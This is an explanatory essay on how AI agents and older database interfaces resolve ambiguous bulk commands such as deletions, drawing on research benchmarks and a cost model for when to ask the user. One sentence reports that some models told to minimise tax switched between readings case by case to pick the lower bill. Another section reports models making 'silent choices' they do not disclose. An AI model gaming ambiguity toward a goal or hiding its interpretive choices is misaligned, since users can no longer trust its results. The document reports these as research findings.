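∀a (album(a) → ∀p ((photo(p) ∧ in(p, a)) → delete(p)))

It can also describe the photos that every album contains:

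∀p ((photo(p) ∧ ∀a (album(a) → in(p, a))) → delete(p))

"Delete the photos in every album" can be read in two ways, depending on whether "every album" stands outside the description of the photos or inside it. Suppose three albums hold 100 photos each, with 20 photos in all three and no other overlap. On the first reading, the agent goes album by album and deletes 260 photos, while on the second it deletes only the 20 that all three albums share.

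### Negation, exceptions and "and"

"Don't delete all the photos" can mean that the agent must keep every photo, ∀p (photo(p) → ¬delete(p)), or that it must keep at least one, ¬∀p (photo(p) → delete(p)), where ¬ means "not". If there is at least one photo, doing nothing complies with both readings. But it will disappoint a user who wanted some of the photos deleted, and the agent can't tell from the sentence which ones.

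Commands that combine negation with "and" are easy to misread. A user who says "Delete everything that isn't in the Henderson and Anderson folders" almost certainly wants to keep both folders. Under a strict logical reading, though, the command covers everything that is not in both folders at once. No message is in both, so an agent following that reading would delete the entire mailbox, including the two folders the user wanted to keep.

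Even without a negation, "and" often means "or". In an example from the survey by Androutsopoulos and colleagues, a user asks for "all applicants who live in California and Arizona". Nobody normally lives in both, so the user wants the people who live in either. A program called EUFID detected when the literal meaning was impossible and replaced "and" with "or". That check doesn't help with "Which minority and female applicants know Fortran?", because an applicant can easily be both. "Delete the unread and flagged messages" is ambiguous in the same way. It may cover only the messages that are both unread and flagged, or every message that is either.

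A sentence with both "and" and "or" can be ambiguous because speech has no brackets to show which conditions go together. "Delete the files that are archived and old or large" could mean archived files that are either old or large, or it could mean files that are both archived and old, plus every large file, archived or not. When Choi and colleagues gave models tax rules of this form and told them to keep the tax low, some of the stronger models switched between readings from case to case, choosing whichever gave the lower bill.

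An exception removes items from the set that a command affects. Given "delete everything except the contracts", the agent takes the contracts out of the set before it deletes anything. Interpreting an exception too narrowly therefore makes the agent delete too much, whereas interpreting "all the old emails" too narrowly makes it delete too little. For instance, if the agent takes "the contracts" to mean only the files in a folder named Contracts, it deletes every contract that the user stored somewhere else.

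It can also be unclear where an exception ends. In "delete the emails from 2023 except the ones from Maria and the invoices", the speaker may want to keep the invoices along with Maria's emails, or to delete the invoices along with the other emails from 2023.

### Modifiers that attach in two places

Androutsopoulos and colleagues compare "List all employees in the company with a driving licence" with the same request ending in "with an export licence". The last phrase describes the employees in the first request and the company in the second. The grammar is identical, so a program can only tell the difference by knowing that people have driving licences and companies have export licences. Some programs instead attached a clause to the nearest noun on its left. Applied to "delete the photos in the album that I shared", this rule makes "that I shared" describe the album, so the agent deletes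 every photo in it, even if the user had shared only three of them.

An adjective or price at the start of a list can also apply either to every item or only to the first. *Probing Ambiguity* (Yin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the request "Show $150 wellness programs and day spas." In the paper's database, this returns two rows if the price applies to both and six if it applies only to the wellness programs. If the request were a deletion, the second reading would therefore affect three times as many records.

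### The command that deletes both copies

So far the reading the user wanted has always been among those the grammar allows. "Delete every file that has a duplicate" is a more awkward case. Let same(x, y) mean that files x and y have the same contents. Taken literally, the command is:

∀x ((file(x) ∧ ∃y (file(y) ∧ y ≠ x ∧ same(x, y))) → delete(x))

The rule "for every file x, if a different file y has the same contents, delete x" deletes originals along with their copies, because duplication works in both directions. If a contract has a copy, the original is also a duplicate of that copy, so both files meet the condition.

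Take a folder of ten files, with three identical copies of a report, two identical copies of a contract, and five files that have no duplicates. The literal command deletes five files and leaves no copy of the report or the contract. The user wanted to lose three files and keep one copy of everything. If T is again the set of deleted files, ∉ means "is not in" and ∃! means "there is exactly one", the wanted result is:

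∀x (file(x) → ∃!y (file(y) ∧ same(x, y) ∧ y ∉ T))

For every file present at the start, exactly one file with the same contents remains at the end. A file has the same contents as itself, so the five files without duplicates must also remain.

Reordering the quantifiers in the literal formula will not produce the reading that keeps one copy of each file. To find it, an agent has to consider why people delete duplicates, which is to save space or reduce clutter without losing anything. Even then, it must choose which copies to keep. Any of the three reports and either of the two contracts could remain, which gives six acceptable results, and the user may care a lot whether the remaining contract is the one in the client's folder or the one in Downloads.

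The result also depends on when the agent checks which files have duplicates. If it searches for all of them first and then deletes the results in one batch, which is the natural way to use most mail and file tools, it deletes every copy in each group. If it checks again before each deletion, the last copy in each group survives because it no longer has a duplicate.

### How earlier programs settled scope

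Programs that translated sentences into logic had to choose an order for the quantifiers. Androutsopoulos and colleagues describe two rules of thumb. One gives wider scope to the quantifier that comes first in the sentence. The other assigns each quantifier a numerical strength and gives wider scope to the stronger one, whatever its position.

Word order and quantifier strength give different readings of "Delete a backup from every server." Under the word-order rule, the agent deletes a single backup because "a backup" comes first. Under the rule that ranks "every" above "a", it deletes one backup from each server, which is the more likely meaning. For "Move every invoice to a new folder", both rules give each invoice its own folder, and most people with 60 invoices would probably be annoyed to find 60 new folders. Speelman and Adriaens also relied on word order and found it surprisingly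 accurate on the range of questions they tested. Such rules can be right most of the time, but they don't include a check for absurd results.

A program can also list every possible order of the quantifiers. Three quantifiers have six possible orders and five have 120, but some make no sense. Hobbs and Shieber published an algorithm in 1987 that generates only the valid ones. In "Send every draft of a report to most reviewers", one order puts "every draft" first, "most reviewers" second and "a report" last. The agent would have to pick out the drafts of a report before the formula had introduced any report. The algorithm excludes this order, which leaves five. A program that can choose among the readings can use the complete list, but five are too many to offer a user over a phone.

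The remaining approach is to leave the order open for a while. Speelman and Adriaens first produced a formula in which each quantifier stayed attached to its noun. In that style, the invoice command would be:

move(every({invoices}), a({new folders}))

This representation records who does what to what, but not which quantifier depends on the other. A separate step chose the order later, so the researchers could improve that choice without changing the rest of the program. They planned to replace the single most probable order with a list of orders and their probabilities.

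An agent benefits from waiting before choosing between readings. It has to find the invoices under either reading, so it can start searching at once. The search may show that the readings don't differ. If there is only one invoice, both readings call for one folder, and if the user has only one album, "the photos in every album" has only one meaning. The agent may also find evidence outside the sentence, such as existing folders with one invoice in each. If it still needs to ask, it knows the alternatives.

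The agent has to settle the scope of a command before the first tool call that changes anything, because a tool call can't leave the scope open. A call to delete messages, for example, specifies particular messages. A model that goes straight from the transcript to that call settles the scope without any visible decision.

### Whether language models notice a second reading

Language models have no separate step for scope, so researchers have to infer a model's interpretation of a sentence from its answers. Early tests mostly measured which reading a model preferred. In *Stochastic LLMs do not Understand Language*, Saba (2023) gave a GPT model the sentence "Every senator in a key electoral state voted for the amendment." The model concluded that there was one such state, although most speakers would assume several. Saba's evidence consists of single examples chosen to make a case. *Scope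 Ambiguities in Large Language Models* (Kamath et al., 2024) tested far more sentences and found that the better models of the time usually chose the reading that people preferred.

Fang, Li and Cong (2025), in *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs*, compared models with native speakers and learners of English and Chinese. They put each sentence after each of two short stories, one for each reading, and measured which story made the sentence more probable. For "Every child climbed a tree", most models preferred the reading with a different tree for each child, as people do. For "A child climbed every tree", people prefer the reading in which one child climbed them all, but nearly all the models leaned towards a different child for each tree. The models were small and old, including GPT-2, so the results are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. They do suggest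 that a model can interpret one word order as people do and still differ from them on the other.

A model can prefer the right reading without noticing that there is another. *AMBROSIA* (Saparina and Lapata, 2024) tests more directly whether models notice both. The model gets a database, a question, and an instruction to write a separate query for each meaning if the question is ambiguous. The benchmark includes 501 questions with ambiguous scope. For example, "What activities does each gym offer?" can mean a list for each gym or only the activities that all the gyms share. "The photos in every album" is ambiguous in the same way. Each database contains at least one shared item, so the two readings always give different results.

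Llama 3 70B, the best of the six models overall, wrote a correct query for 90.4% of the scope questions once people had reworded them to have a single meaning, so it was capable of expressing either reading. On the ambiguous versions, it found 41.5% of the readings, while a model that always gave exactly one of the two readings correctly would score 50%. It found both readings in only 2.9% of cases. When Llama found a correct reading, it was the gym-by-gym one over 80% of the time. With the albums, an agent with that preference would delete 260 photos instead of 20.

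Later papers report only combined results for scope, attachment and vagueness. The table shows how often each system found every reading of a question.

| System | Questions | All readings found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 131 ambiguous | 16.0% |
| Small model trained to list readings | 131 ambiguous | 74.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted | 131 ambiguous, 309 unambiguous | 59.0% |
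| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an adversary | 131 ambiguous, 309 unambiguous | 75.8% |

The top two rows come from Saparina and Lapata's *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), which now includes a model from March 2026. The small model has only 4 billion parameters, but it did much better than GPT-5.4 because Saparina and Lapata rewarded it during training for covering all the correct answers. The bottom two rows come from Yin and colleagues and can't be compared with the top two, because a question with one meaning needs only one correct query. Newer models are now in use and may well do better.

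In Yin and colleagues' system, one copy of Claude proposes the most likely reading, and another copy, the adversary, has to look for a different one. Both Claude rows use the same underlying model, so the 17-point gain comes from forcing it away from its first idea. This is fairly good evidence that a model can find more readings than it offers when simply asked for them.

A system that finds every reading can still list too many. The small trained model always wrote five queries, and for 336 of the 440 questions they gave more distinct results than there were real readings. The adversary system did this for 145 questions, and it produced exactly the right set of readings for 49.1%. *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (2025) tested models on 900 ambiguous Chinese sentences. The models missed real alternatives, and when told to look for them, they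 also produced far-fetched ones.

The AMBROSIA scores probably understate how well models understand the questions. In *Disambiguate First Parse Later*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) gave a query-writing model the correct readings, written out by people, and it still got the full set of queries right for only 49.0% of the ambiguous questions. Some failures on this benchmark therefore come from writing the SQL rather than from understanding the question. Mail tools are usually simpler to use than SQL, so an agent might make fewer errors of this kind.

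Giving a model the same command several times and comparing its answers may not reveal that the command is ambiguous. Saparina and Lapata tried this with the small model before its special training, taking five and then ten separate answers to each question. It brought no improvement on AMBROSIA because the model kept returning to the same reading. If larger models behave similarly, ten identical interpretations of "delete the photos in every album" would show only that the model strongly prefers that reading.

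*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models often recognised an ambiguous question when asked directly whether it was ambiguous, but rarely mentioned the ambiguity when asked to answer it. They were even less likely to ask for clarification when they had retrieved documents, whether or not the question was ambiguous. An agent that has just searched a mailbox is in much the same position, because the list of matching messages makes the command look clearer than it was.

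## What database interfaces learned about ambiguous updates

A program can sometimes answer each meaning of an ambiguous question instead of choosing one. Parlance, a commercial database interface that Androutsopoulos and colleagues describe, did this when a user asked for the average salary of "blacks and hispanics". It printed one table with the average for each group ($42,481.81 for 11 Black employees and $45,230.00 for 10 Hispanic employees) and a second with the average for all 21 ($43,790.47).

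If the user had told the program to set all 21 salaries to the average, it would have had to choose, because each person can have only one salary. Few interfaces of that period accepted updates, meaning requests to change the data. One that did was ASK, which kept records of ships. When a user typed "Home port of the Tokyo Maru is Hong Kong", ASK replaced the old home port, Yokohama, but when the user typed "The cargo of the Tokyo Maru is coal", it added coal to the existing cargo, grain.

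ASK treated those two sentences differently, even though they have the same form, because its database allowed a ship only one home port but several kinds of cargo. That rule can fail, for instance if the ship has just unloaded its grain, but ASK reported each time whether it had replaced the old value or added to it, so the user could spot the mistake. A mail agent also has to choose between replacing and adding when a user says "The label for these is Taxes", because a Gmail message can carry several labels.

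### One request, two ways to carry it out

Davidson and Kaplan's *Natural Language Access to Data Bases* (1983) is the fullest early study of the problem. Their Stanford prototype, PIQUE, accepted typed questions and updates in English. In their main example, one table lists each employee's department and another lists each department's manager. Neither table links an employee directly to a manager.

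A user asks for a list of employees and their managers, then types "Change Brown's manager from Jones to Baker." Brown works in Sales, which Jones manages, and Baker manages Marketing. A program can carry out the request by putting Baker in charge of Sales or by moving Brown to Marketing.

| Employee | Manager before | If Baker takes over Sales | If Brown moves to Marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Fisher | Fisher | Fisher |
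| White | Baker | Baker | Baker |
| Brown | Jones | Baker | Baker |
| Smith | Jones | Baker | Jones |
| Pullum | Jones | Baker | Jones |

In Davidson and Kaplan's illustration, a program with no way of choosing puts Baker in charge of Sales and replies "Done." The user discovers the mistake by accident, when a query for the average salary of Jones's employees returns $0.

The request is ambiguous even though it contains no vague words and its grammar allows only one structure. The ambiguity arises because the user sees a simple list of names while the database stores something more complicated. The same problem can occur in a mailbox. If a user says "Change the label on Maria's email from Urgent to Done", an agent can swap the label on that one message, or it can rename the label, which changes every message that carries it.

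Davidson and Kaplan state the goal exactly. Let D be the database and F the function that turns it into what the user sees, which they call the user's view. Here F(D) is the list of employees and managers. The user asks for a change u to that list. Because no table stores the list, the program must instead change the underlying tables, which produces a new database D′. The ideal change satisfies this equation:

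u(F(D)) = F(D′)

The equation means that the user should afterwards see the old list with only the requested change. Moving Brown satisfies it, but putting Baker in charge of Sales does not. There may be several changes to the tables that satisfy the equation, or none. Questions don't have this problem, because every correct way of looking up Brown's manager gives the same answer.

### How PIQUE chose

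PIQUE handled an update in four phases. It first inferred the user's view from the conversation, including only the things the user had mentioned. In the Brown example, the view contains employees and managers. It leaves out departments, which the program needs to connect the two, because the user never mentioned them. PIQUE also kept earlier views and checked each new request against them, most recent first, in case the user had returned to an earlier topic. This method tends to underestimate what users know. Davidson and Kaplan accepted that because they preferred a program that explains too much to one that refers to things the user has never heard of.

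PIQUE then generated candidate updates. There are usually endless ways to change a database to make a sentence true, such as inventing dummy records, so the program considered only changes that the user's wording suggested. Suppose a ship called Totor is in dock 12 in Naples. "Change Totor to Pequod" can only mean renaming the ship. "Change the ship in dock 12 to Pequod" could also mean bringing in a different ship. "Change the ship in Naples to Pequod" adds a third possibility, moving another dock to Naples with the Pequod in it. The three phrases refer to the same ship but suggest different actions, so an agent that immediately replaces a description with the item it refers to loses evidence about which action the user wants.

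The third phase ranked the candidates by how little they would disrupt the user's view. Davidson and Kaplan took this idea from the philosopher David Lewis's work on statements such as "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over." To judge the statement, Lewis considered the possible world that differs from ours as little as it can while kangaroos lack tails. In that world they do not walk on crutches. PIQUE likewise looked for the nearest state of the database in which the request was fulfilled, using this order:

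| Rank | Kind of candidate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Cannot disturb the rest of the view | Moving Brown to Marketing |
| Second | Could have side effects in the view | Putting Baker in charge of Sales |
| Third | Goes against a guideline about what rarely changes | Moving a whole department to Los Angeles because the user asked to move Adams there |
| Never carried out | Breaks a rule of the database | Giving Smith an employee number that Adams already has |

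The guidelines came from the database's designer, who could mark an item such as a department's location as unlikely to change. PIQUE would still go against a guideline if it had no better candidate. It never carried out an update that broke a rule, but it still generated such candidates so that it could show the user why a request had failed.

A side effect is any change in the user's view beyond the one requested. PIQUE ranked candidates by the side effects they could have in some state of the database, regardless of how many they would have at the time. Moving Brown can never change anyone else's manager, because each employee has one department, but replacing the department's manager might, because a department can have many employees. If Brown were the only person in Sales, both candidates would produce the same list, but PIQUE would still rank moving Brown first.

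This kept the program from responding differently to the same request depending on who had recently joined Sales. It also saved time, because PIQUE could rank the candidates from the database's structure without reading the records. The same reasoning applies to Maria's email. Relabelling one message can never affect another, but renaming the label can, even if only one message carries it today.

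In the last phase, PIQUE carried out the best candidate if it was clearly better than the others and told the user about any side effects. If no candidate was allowed, it explained why. If the ranking ended in a tie, it asked the user.

In Davidson and Kaplan's example of a tie, the user lists which vice presidents are in charge of which departments, then asks the program to replace Lasker with Kline for Sales. In the database, vice presidents run divisions and departments belong to divisions. PIQUE could put Kline in charge of Lasker's division, which also contains Inventory, or move Sales to the division that Kline runs jointly with Hannan. A user who had never heard of the divisions couldn't choose between options described that way, so PIQUE described their visible effects. Kline would also replace Lasker for Inventory with the first option, and Hannan would also be in charge of Sales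 with the second. If the user still couldn't choose, PIQUE dropped the request.

An agent could describe its options in the same way. It could ask about the user's mail ("Shall I also delete 460 messages that are outside the Henderson folder?") rather than about the mail program ("Shall I search by folder or by text?"). Most people could answer the first question.

PIQUE could still surprise its users. In the fuller database Davidson and Kaplan used for their demonstrations, Sales is in San Francisco and Marketing is in Los Angeles, so moving Brown also changes Brown's location, division and vice president. PIQUE listed the side effects as "None", because the user had asked only about employees and managers. If the view covers only what the user has mentioned, the program can miss a change the user would care about a great deal.

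Davidson and Kaplan also acknowledge that if the user meant that Baker had hired a different person named Brown, no program would be likely to work that out. They argue that the ranking is good enough in most cases, but their evidence is a handful of sample dialogues, and they report no trial with users.

### Where least disruption stops helping

PIQUE's rule suits requests in which the user has specified exactly what should change. If a user says "Delete Friday's team meeting" and the meeting repeats every week, the agent should remove only that meeting. If some of the 180 messages in reading A belong to conversations with recent replies, the agent should delete only the old messages, not the whole conversations. In both cases the agent knows what the user requested, so it can recognise any further change as a side effect.

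The four readings of the Henderson command differ on what the user requested. Suppose the agent deletes the 640 messages covered by reading C. If the user meant A, 460 of those deletions are side effects, but if the user meant C, none are. The agent can't determine which reading is right by counting side effects, because it has to choose a reading before it can count them.

An agent could count all the changes instead and choose the reading with the fewest. Among A, B and C, it would choose A, which is a reasonable guess. But if the agent also considers that it may have misheard the name, it would choose D and delete the Anderson folder, because that folder holds only 95 messages.

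Some commands from the discussion of quantifiers show the same weakness. The last row assumes ten servers.

| Command | Smaller reading deletes | Larger reading deletes | Probably meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Delete every file that has a duplicate" | 3 files | 5 files | Smaller |
| "In every project folder, delete everything except the newest file" | 348 files | 359 files | Smaller |
| "Delete the photos in every album" | 20 photos | 260 photos | Larger |
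| "Delete a backup from every server" | 1 backup | 10 backups | Larger |

These examples are invented, so the even split doesn't show how often the smaller reading is right in practice. The purpose of deleting duplicates favours the smaller reading in the first row, and the phrase "in every project folder" favours it in the second. Neither reason depends on the number of files. Choosing the smallest set, like the rule that gives the first quantifier wider scope, can produce an absurd result without warning.

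The rule also favours the strictest cut-off for any vague word. Asked to "delete the big files", an agent that always minimised disruption would delete only the biggest file, or perhaps none. Deleting fewer items can still be a sensible first step while the meaning is uncertain, since the agent can delete the rest later, but that doesn't show that the user meant the smaller set.

### Restating the request before running it

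Other researchers had the program state its interpretation and let the user check it. Edgar Codd, who devised the relational model on which most modern databases rely, took this approach at IBM. *RENDEZVOUS Version 1* (Codd, Arnold and colleagues, 1978) presented an experimental system for people who used databases only occasionally. Rendezvous discussed the question with the user and sent nothing to the database until the user was satisfied with the interpretation (Templeton and Burger, *Problems in Natural-Language Interface to DSMS with Examples from EUFID*, 1983).

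A restatement can distinguish readings A, B and C only if it is more specific than the user's own words. One solution is to generate it from the formal query the program is about to run. *The REMIT System for Paraphrasing Relational Query Expressions into Natural Language* (Lowden and De Roeck, 1986) described a program that did this. A separate interface translated the user's English into a formal query, and REMIT translated the query back into English for the user to check. A mail agent that did the same would have to mention the folder and the cut-off date, because its tool call contains both.

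ASK restated requests more briefly. One user asked whether any ship's destination was unknown, then typed "What is it?" ASK repeated the second question with "it" replaced by "the ship whose destination is unknown", so the user had only one phrase to check.

Thompson, Ross and colleagues, in *Building Usable Menu-Based Natural Language Interfaces To Databases* (1983), were sceptical of long restatements, observing that users have trouble comparing a restatement with what they typed and often struggle to choose between several paraphrases. In their own system, users built each sentence from menus that offered only words the program could handle next. One sample command, "Delete parts whose part status is between 10 and 20", gives a range where a speaker might have said "the low-status parts". If a sentence could still be read in two ways, the program showed both structures, using numbers and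 indentation to mark which phrases belonged together. These methods would not work well for someone talking to a phone.

In *Constructing an Interactive Natural Language Interface for Relational Databases* (2014), Li and Jagadish measured how much such checking helps. Their system, NaLIR, resolved easy ambiguities without telling the user. For each hard one, it offered up to five interpretations and used the most likely one until the user chose another. For example, "VLDB" in a question about research papers could refer to a conference or a journal. NaLIR assumed the conference, told the user, and offered the journal as an alternative.

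Fourteen people with little knowledge of database languages took part. They received Chinese descriptions of search tasks and wrote the questions in English, so that they couldn't copy the wording. Each person did one group of tasks with the explanations and choices switched on and a different group with them switched off. The times are averages for the tasks they completed correctly.

| Tasks | Correct with choices | Correct without | Time with choices | Time without |
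|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 34 of 34 | 26 of 32 | 48 seconds | 34 seconds |
| Medium | 34 of 34 | 23 of 34 | 70 seconds | 42 seconds |
| Hard | 20 of 30 | 15 of 32 | 103 seconds | 51 seconds |

Even with the choices, participants failed 10 of the 30 hard tasks. Sometimes none of the five interpretations offered was correct, and users had to notice this.

Without the explanations, users noticed only 7 of their failures, 5 of them because the answer was empty. This suggests that people are unlikely to catch a wrong bulk deletion from its result, because an agent that deletes the wrong 180 messages still reports success. With the explanations, users still accepted 4 wrong answers because the explanations were themselves ambiguous.

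A more recent system, *PLEASQLARIFY* (Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2026), has a language model write many possible queries for one request, groups those that would produce the same outcome, and asks the user only about differences between the groups. The paper also cites a collection of 2,459 conversations in which people asked human database experts for queries. In 31.9% of these, at least one request needed clarification, so even experts could not always tell what people wanted.

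### Settings that refuse an unrestricted change

Some databases include a cruder protection that checks the command without considering what the user meant. In SQL, a statement's WHERE clause restricts which rows it affects. Someone who types DELETE and forgets the WHERE clause normally deletes every row in the table. The manual for MySQL, a widely used database program, recommends a startup option for beginners called "safe-updates", also called "i-am-a-dummy". With the option on, MySQL rejects an update or deletion unless the statement restricts the rows by a key (a column the database has indexed for searching) or caps their number with a LIMIT clause.

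Suppose a mailbox is a MySQL table with "folder" as a key. The first statement below produces an error and the second runs:

DELETE FROM emails;

DELETE FROM emails WHERE folder = 'Henderson';

The second statement is reading B, and it deletes all 420 messages. It would still run if the user had meant the 180 old ones, or had said "Anderson". The option checks whether a restriction exists but cannot check whether it is the right one. A LIMIT clause also satisfies the option, although it controls only how many rows are deleted, not which ones.

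The option can also block a harmless statement. MySQL rejects an attempt to delete a single message by its subject line if the subject is not a key. It may reject the statement even when it names a key, if the database does not use the index for that search.

Safe-updates mode also limits search results to 1,000 rows unless the search sets its own limit, but it doesn't apply that limit to deletions. An agent that lists the messages in a folder before deleting them could see 1,000 and then delete 5,000 with the same condition. To avoid this, it should ask the database for a count, which the limit doesn't affect because it comes back as a single row.

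A mail agent could follow a similar rule and refuse any deletion that lacks a folder, sender or date. This would block a tool call that had lost its restriction by mistake, but not the strict logical reading of "Delete everything that isn't in the Henderson and Anderson folders", which empties the mailbox even though the call contains a condition.

### Choices that models don't report

Language models have made it much easier to turn a request into a correct database query, but when a request has several possible meanings, they often choose one without telling the user. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) call these "silent choices" in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* and introduce a test for them, SpecBridge.

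One of their examples is a request for "the average rental price per day" of a group of films. Suppose one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days. The daily prices are $3 and $1, which average $2. Dividing the average price of $6 by the average rental of four days gives $1.50. Both calculations are reasonable, and someone who sees only the result can't tell which one the model used.

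The test has 204 sets of three requests. In each set, one request leaves a choice like this open and the other two each specify one of the meanings, with the rest of the wording unchanged. If a model answers both specific requests correctly but gives only one answer to the open request, it must have been able to calculate the other. The instructions also told the models to state their assumptions and to write queries for any other meaning that the request supported.

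The four models answered 80% to 98% of the specific requests correctly. On the sets where a model got both specific requests right, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave both answers to the open request 58% of the time, GPT-6 Sol 48%, Claude Haiku 4.5 31% and GPT-6 Luna 15%. The models mentioned that there was a choice in only 38% to 70% of all 204 sets. When they stated which meaning they had used, the statement matched the query at least 99% of the time. That is encouraging for restatements, which help only if they describe what the program will do.

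The models were worst at noticing ties. Two heroes in the database share the greatest height, so a query for "Who is the tallest superhero?" could return either one hero or both. No model gave both answers for more than one of the 22 sets that involved a tie. An agent told to delete the oldest backup may likewise find two with the same date, and the command doesn't specify whether to delete one or both.

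What a query counts can matter even more. For a question about how many bank accounts had made a certain kind of transaction, one query counted every matching transaction and returned 2,260, while another counted each account once and returned 55. An agent that tells a user how many emails it will delete could make a similar mistake by counting conversations instead of messages.

Xu, Lin and Ma also tested a remedy in which the model first lists the meanings of a request, then answers each one separately, and the program shows identical results only once. They compared this with asking a clarifying question, using a simulated user who had one meaning in mind. Answering every meaning took 35.0 fewer user turns per 100 requests on questions from AMBROSIA, the benchmark of ambiguous questions, and 40.8 fewer on the researchers' own questions. The simulated user always recognised the meaning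 it wanted, so real people would probably save fewer turns.

This works for questions because an extra answer only gives the user a little more to read. But the effects of extra deletions add up, and some interpretations of a command exclude each other. For example, an agent can't put 60 invoices in one folder and also in 60 separate ones.

Starting with a list of results also wouldn't save any turns before a deletion, because the user would still have to say which reading they meant, just as they would if the agent started with a question. The method is quicker when the user asks a question because the first reply may already contain the answer.

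Deleting messages is an update, but an agent can still use the first half of the method because finding them takes only a query. It can search for A, B and C separately to learn how much the readings differ before it speaks to the user.

Xu, Lin and Ma also studied what a program should do once the user has chosen a meaning, which applies directly to deletions. Many systems have a model rewrite the request to include the user's choice, but a program can instead keep the original request and add the choice as a clause. In a test of 363 meanings, adding a clause led to correct queries 80.7% of the time. The two kinds of rewriting they tested scored 8.5 and 10.5 percentage points lower. The rewritten requests usually kept the user's choice but lost something else.

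After the Henderson command, the user might answer the agent's question with "just the ones in the folder". If the agent then rewrites the request as "Delete the emails in the Henderson folder", it follows the answer but drops the word "old", and will delete 240 messages too many.

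## When the agent should ask, and what to ask

Once an agent has searched for each of the four Henderson readings separately, it can judge whether they differ enough to justify asking the user.

### Comparing the affected sets

An agent could handle any bulk command in four steps:

1. List the plausible readings, including likely mishearings and any second meaning of the verb.
2. Run each reading as a read-only search and keep a list of the messages it finds.
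3. Compare the lists, and merge readings that would do the same thing to the same messages.
4. Ask the user only if the remaining readings differ in a way that matters.

The first step needs the most care because the agent can't compare readings it didn't list. The SpecBridge results showed that language models seldom give a second reading unprompted, so the agent's instructions should require several. A model given only the word "Henderson" is also unlikely to suggest "Anderson", so the agent needs a separate check for folder names that sound alike.

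Counting the messages is not enough in the second step, because two readings of the command could each match 180 messages and have only half of them in common.

The third step sometimes removes an ambiguity. If nobody had written about the Henderson project for three years, everything in the folder would be old by any sensible cut-off, so readings A and B would cover the same items.

Whether a difference between two readings of a command matters depends on which messages it affects as well as how many. If the readings differ by three delivery notices, and the agent is only moving mail to the trash, a question would bother the user more than the mistake would. A question would be worth asking if the three messages were signed contracts.

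### A test with database questions

In *AskWise*, Liang, Mei and Fan (2026) tested a procedure of this kind on database queries. In their example, a user asks for total revenue without saying whether to include pending orders. Three completed orders are worth $60, $10 and $30, and a pending order has no recorded amount. Both interpretations return $100 because the database skips the missing amount. If that amount were $50, the total would be $150 with pending orders and $100 without them.

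The program could therefore ask what the user meant or what the pending order was worth, and the answer to one question can make the other unnecessary. If the user wants only completed orders, the program doesn't need the pending order's amount. If the amount is zero, it doesn't matter whether the user meant to include that order.

AskWise runs the possible queries on the possible versions of the data. It asks about a choice only after finding a case where changing that choice alone changes the result. Once every remaining combination gives the same answer, it returns that answer, even if some choices are still open.

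Changing one thing at a time also helps with the Henderson command. A and B differ only in the age of the messages, which accounts for 240 of them, and A and C differ only in location, which accounts for 460. B and C differ by 700 messages, but they differ in both age and location, since B covers mail of any age in one folder and C covers old mail anywhere. Comparing those two therefore doesn't show the agent what to ask about.

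Liang and colleagues compared several policies on 120 tasks with invented sales records. Each task had one open choice about the user's meaning and three about duplicate records, each with two options, so there were 16 combinations. They treated each combination as the correct one in turn, which made 1,920 episodes.

| Policy | Questions per episode | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Act on one reading | 0 | 580 |
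| Ask about everything | 4 | 0 |
| AskWise | 0.84 | 0 |

When the program asked about every choice, 79.11% of its questions were irrelevant, because changing that choice alone would not have changed the result. To avoid asking those questions, AskWise ran about 13 of the 16 possible queries in an average episode. This is worthwhile if each query takes a fraction of a second.

The set-up guaranteed the perfect scores, because the true combination was always on the program's list, the simulated user always told the truth, and the program stopped only when all remaining combinations agreed. None of the queries changed any data. The more informative result is that the program needed fewer than one question per episode instead of four.

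Two readings that give the same result on today's data can give different results once the data changes. Liang and colleagues ran 1,206 pairs of queries, each pair expressing two readings of one question, before and after swapping two values in the database. In 424 pairs, the two queries returned the same result before the swap but different results after it.

Two readings of a command may match the same messages now but different ones later. This hardly matters for a one-off deletion, as long as the agent deletes exactly the messages on the lists it compared. If it searches again when it deletes, the readings may no longer match the same messages, because mail has arrived or moved in the meantime. A standing instruction such as "always archive the receipts" is riskier. Two readings of "receipts" might cover the same 30 messages today and different ones next week, so the agent should settle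 which one the user means, even though the choice makes no difference yet.

### Weighing a question against a mistake

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gave interface designers a rule for deciding when a program should ask the user. Horvitz's program LookOut read each email a user opened and estimated how likely the user was to want a calendar appointment. It then went ahead, asked the user, or did nothing, depending on that probability and on the benefits and drawbacks of each option.

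Let p be the probability that the user wants an action, and let u stand for how good an outcome is:

value of acting = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, not wanted)

value of not acting = p × u(don't act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(don't act, not wanted)

The two values are equal at one probability, p\*, and acting is better above it. Suppose that doing the right thing costs nothing, an unwanted action costs w, and leaving out a wanted one costs m. Then the equations give:

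p\* = w / (w + m)

A program that can also ask needs two probability thresholds, as Mutlu explains in lecture slides. It acts above the higher threshold, does nothing below the lower one, and asks in between.

A bulk command has more than two possible outcomes, but the same reasoning applies. The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to A, 0.2 to B, 0.25 to C and 0.05 to D. The penalty is 0.1 for each message it wrongly leaves behind, 0.2 for each one it wrongly moves to the trash, and 10 for each one it wrongly erases for good. Asking a question that settles the matter carries a penalty of 20, the same as leaving 200 unwanted messages in the mailbox.

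If the agent moves A to the trash and the user meant B, it has missed 240 messages, for a penalty of 24. If the user meant D, it has wrongly trashed 180 messages (36) and missed 95 (9.5), for a total of 45.5. The last column shows the sum of the penalties, each multiplied by the probability of that reading.

| The agent... | User meant A | User meant B | User meant C | User meant D | Expected cost |
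|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves A to the trash | 0 | 24 | 46 | 45.5 | 18.6 |
| Moves B to the trash | 48 | 0 | 94 | 93.5 | 52.2 |
| Moves C to the trash | 92 | 116 | 0 | 137.5 | 76.1 |
| Moves D to the trash | 37 | 61 | 83 | 0 | 51.5 |
| Erases A permanently | 0 | 24 | 46 | 1,809.5 | 106.8 |
| Does nothing | 18 | 42 | 64 | 9.5 | 33.9 |
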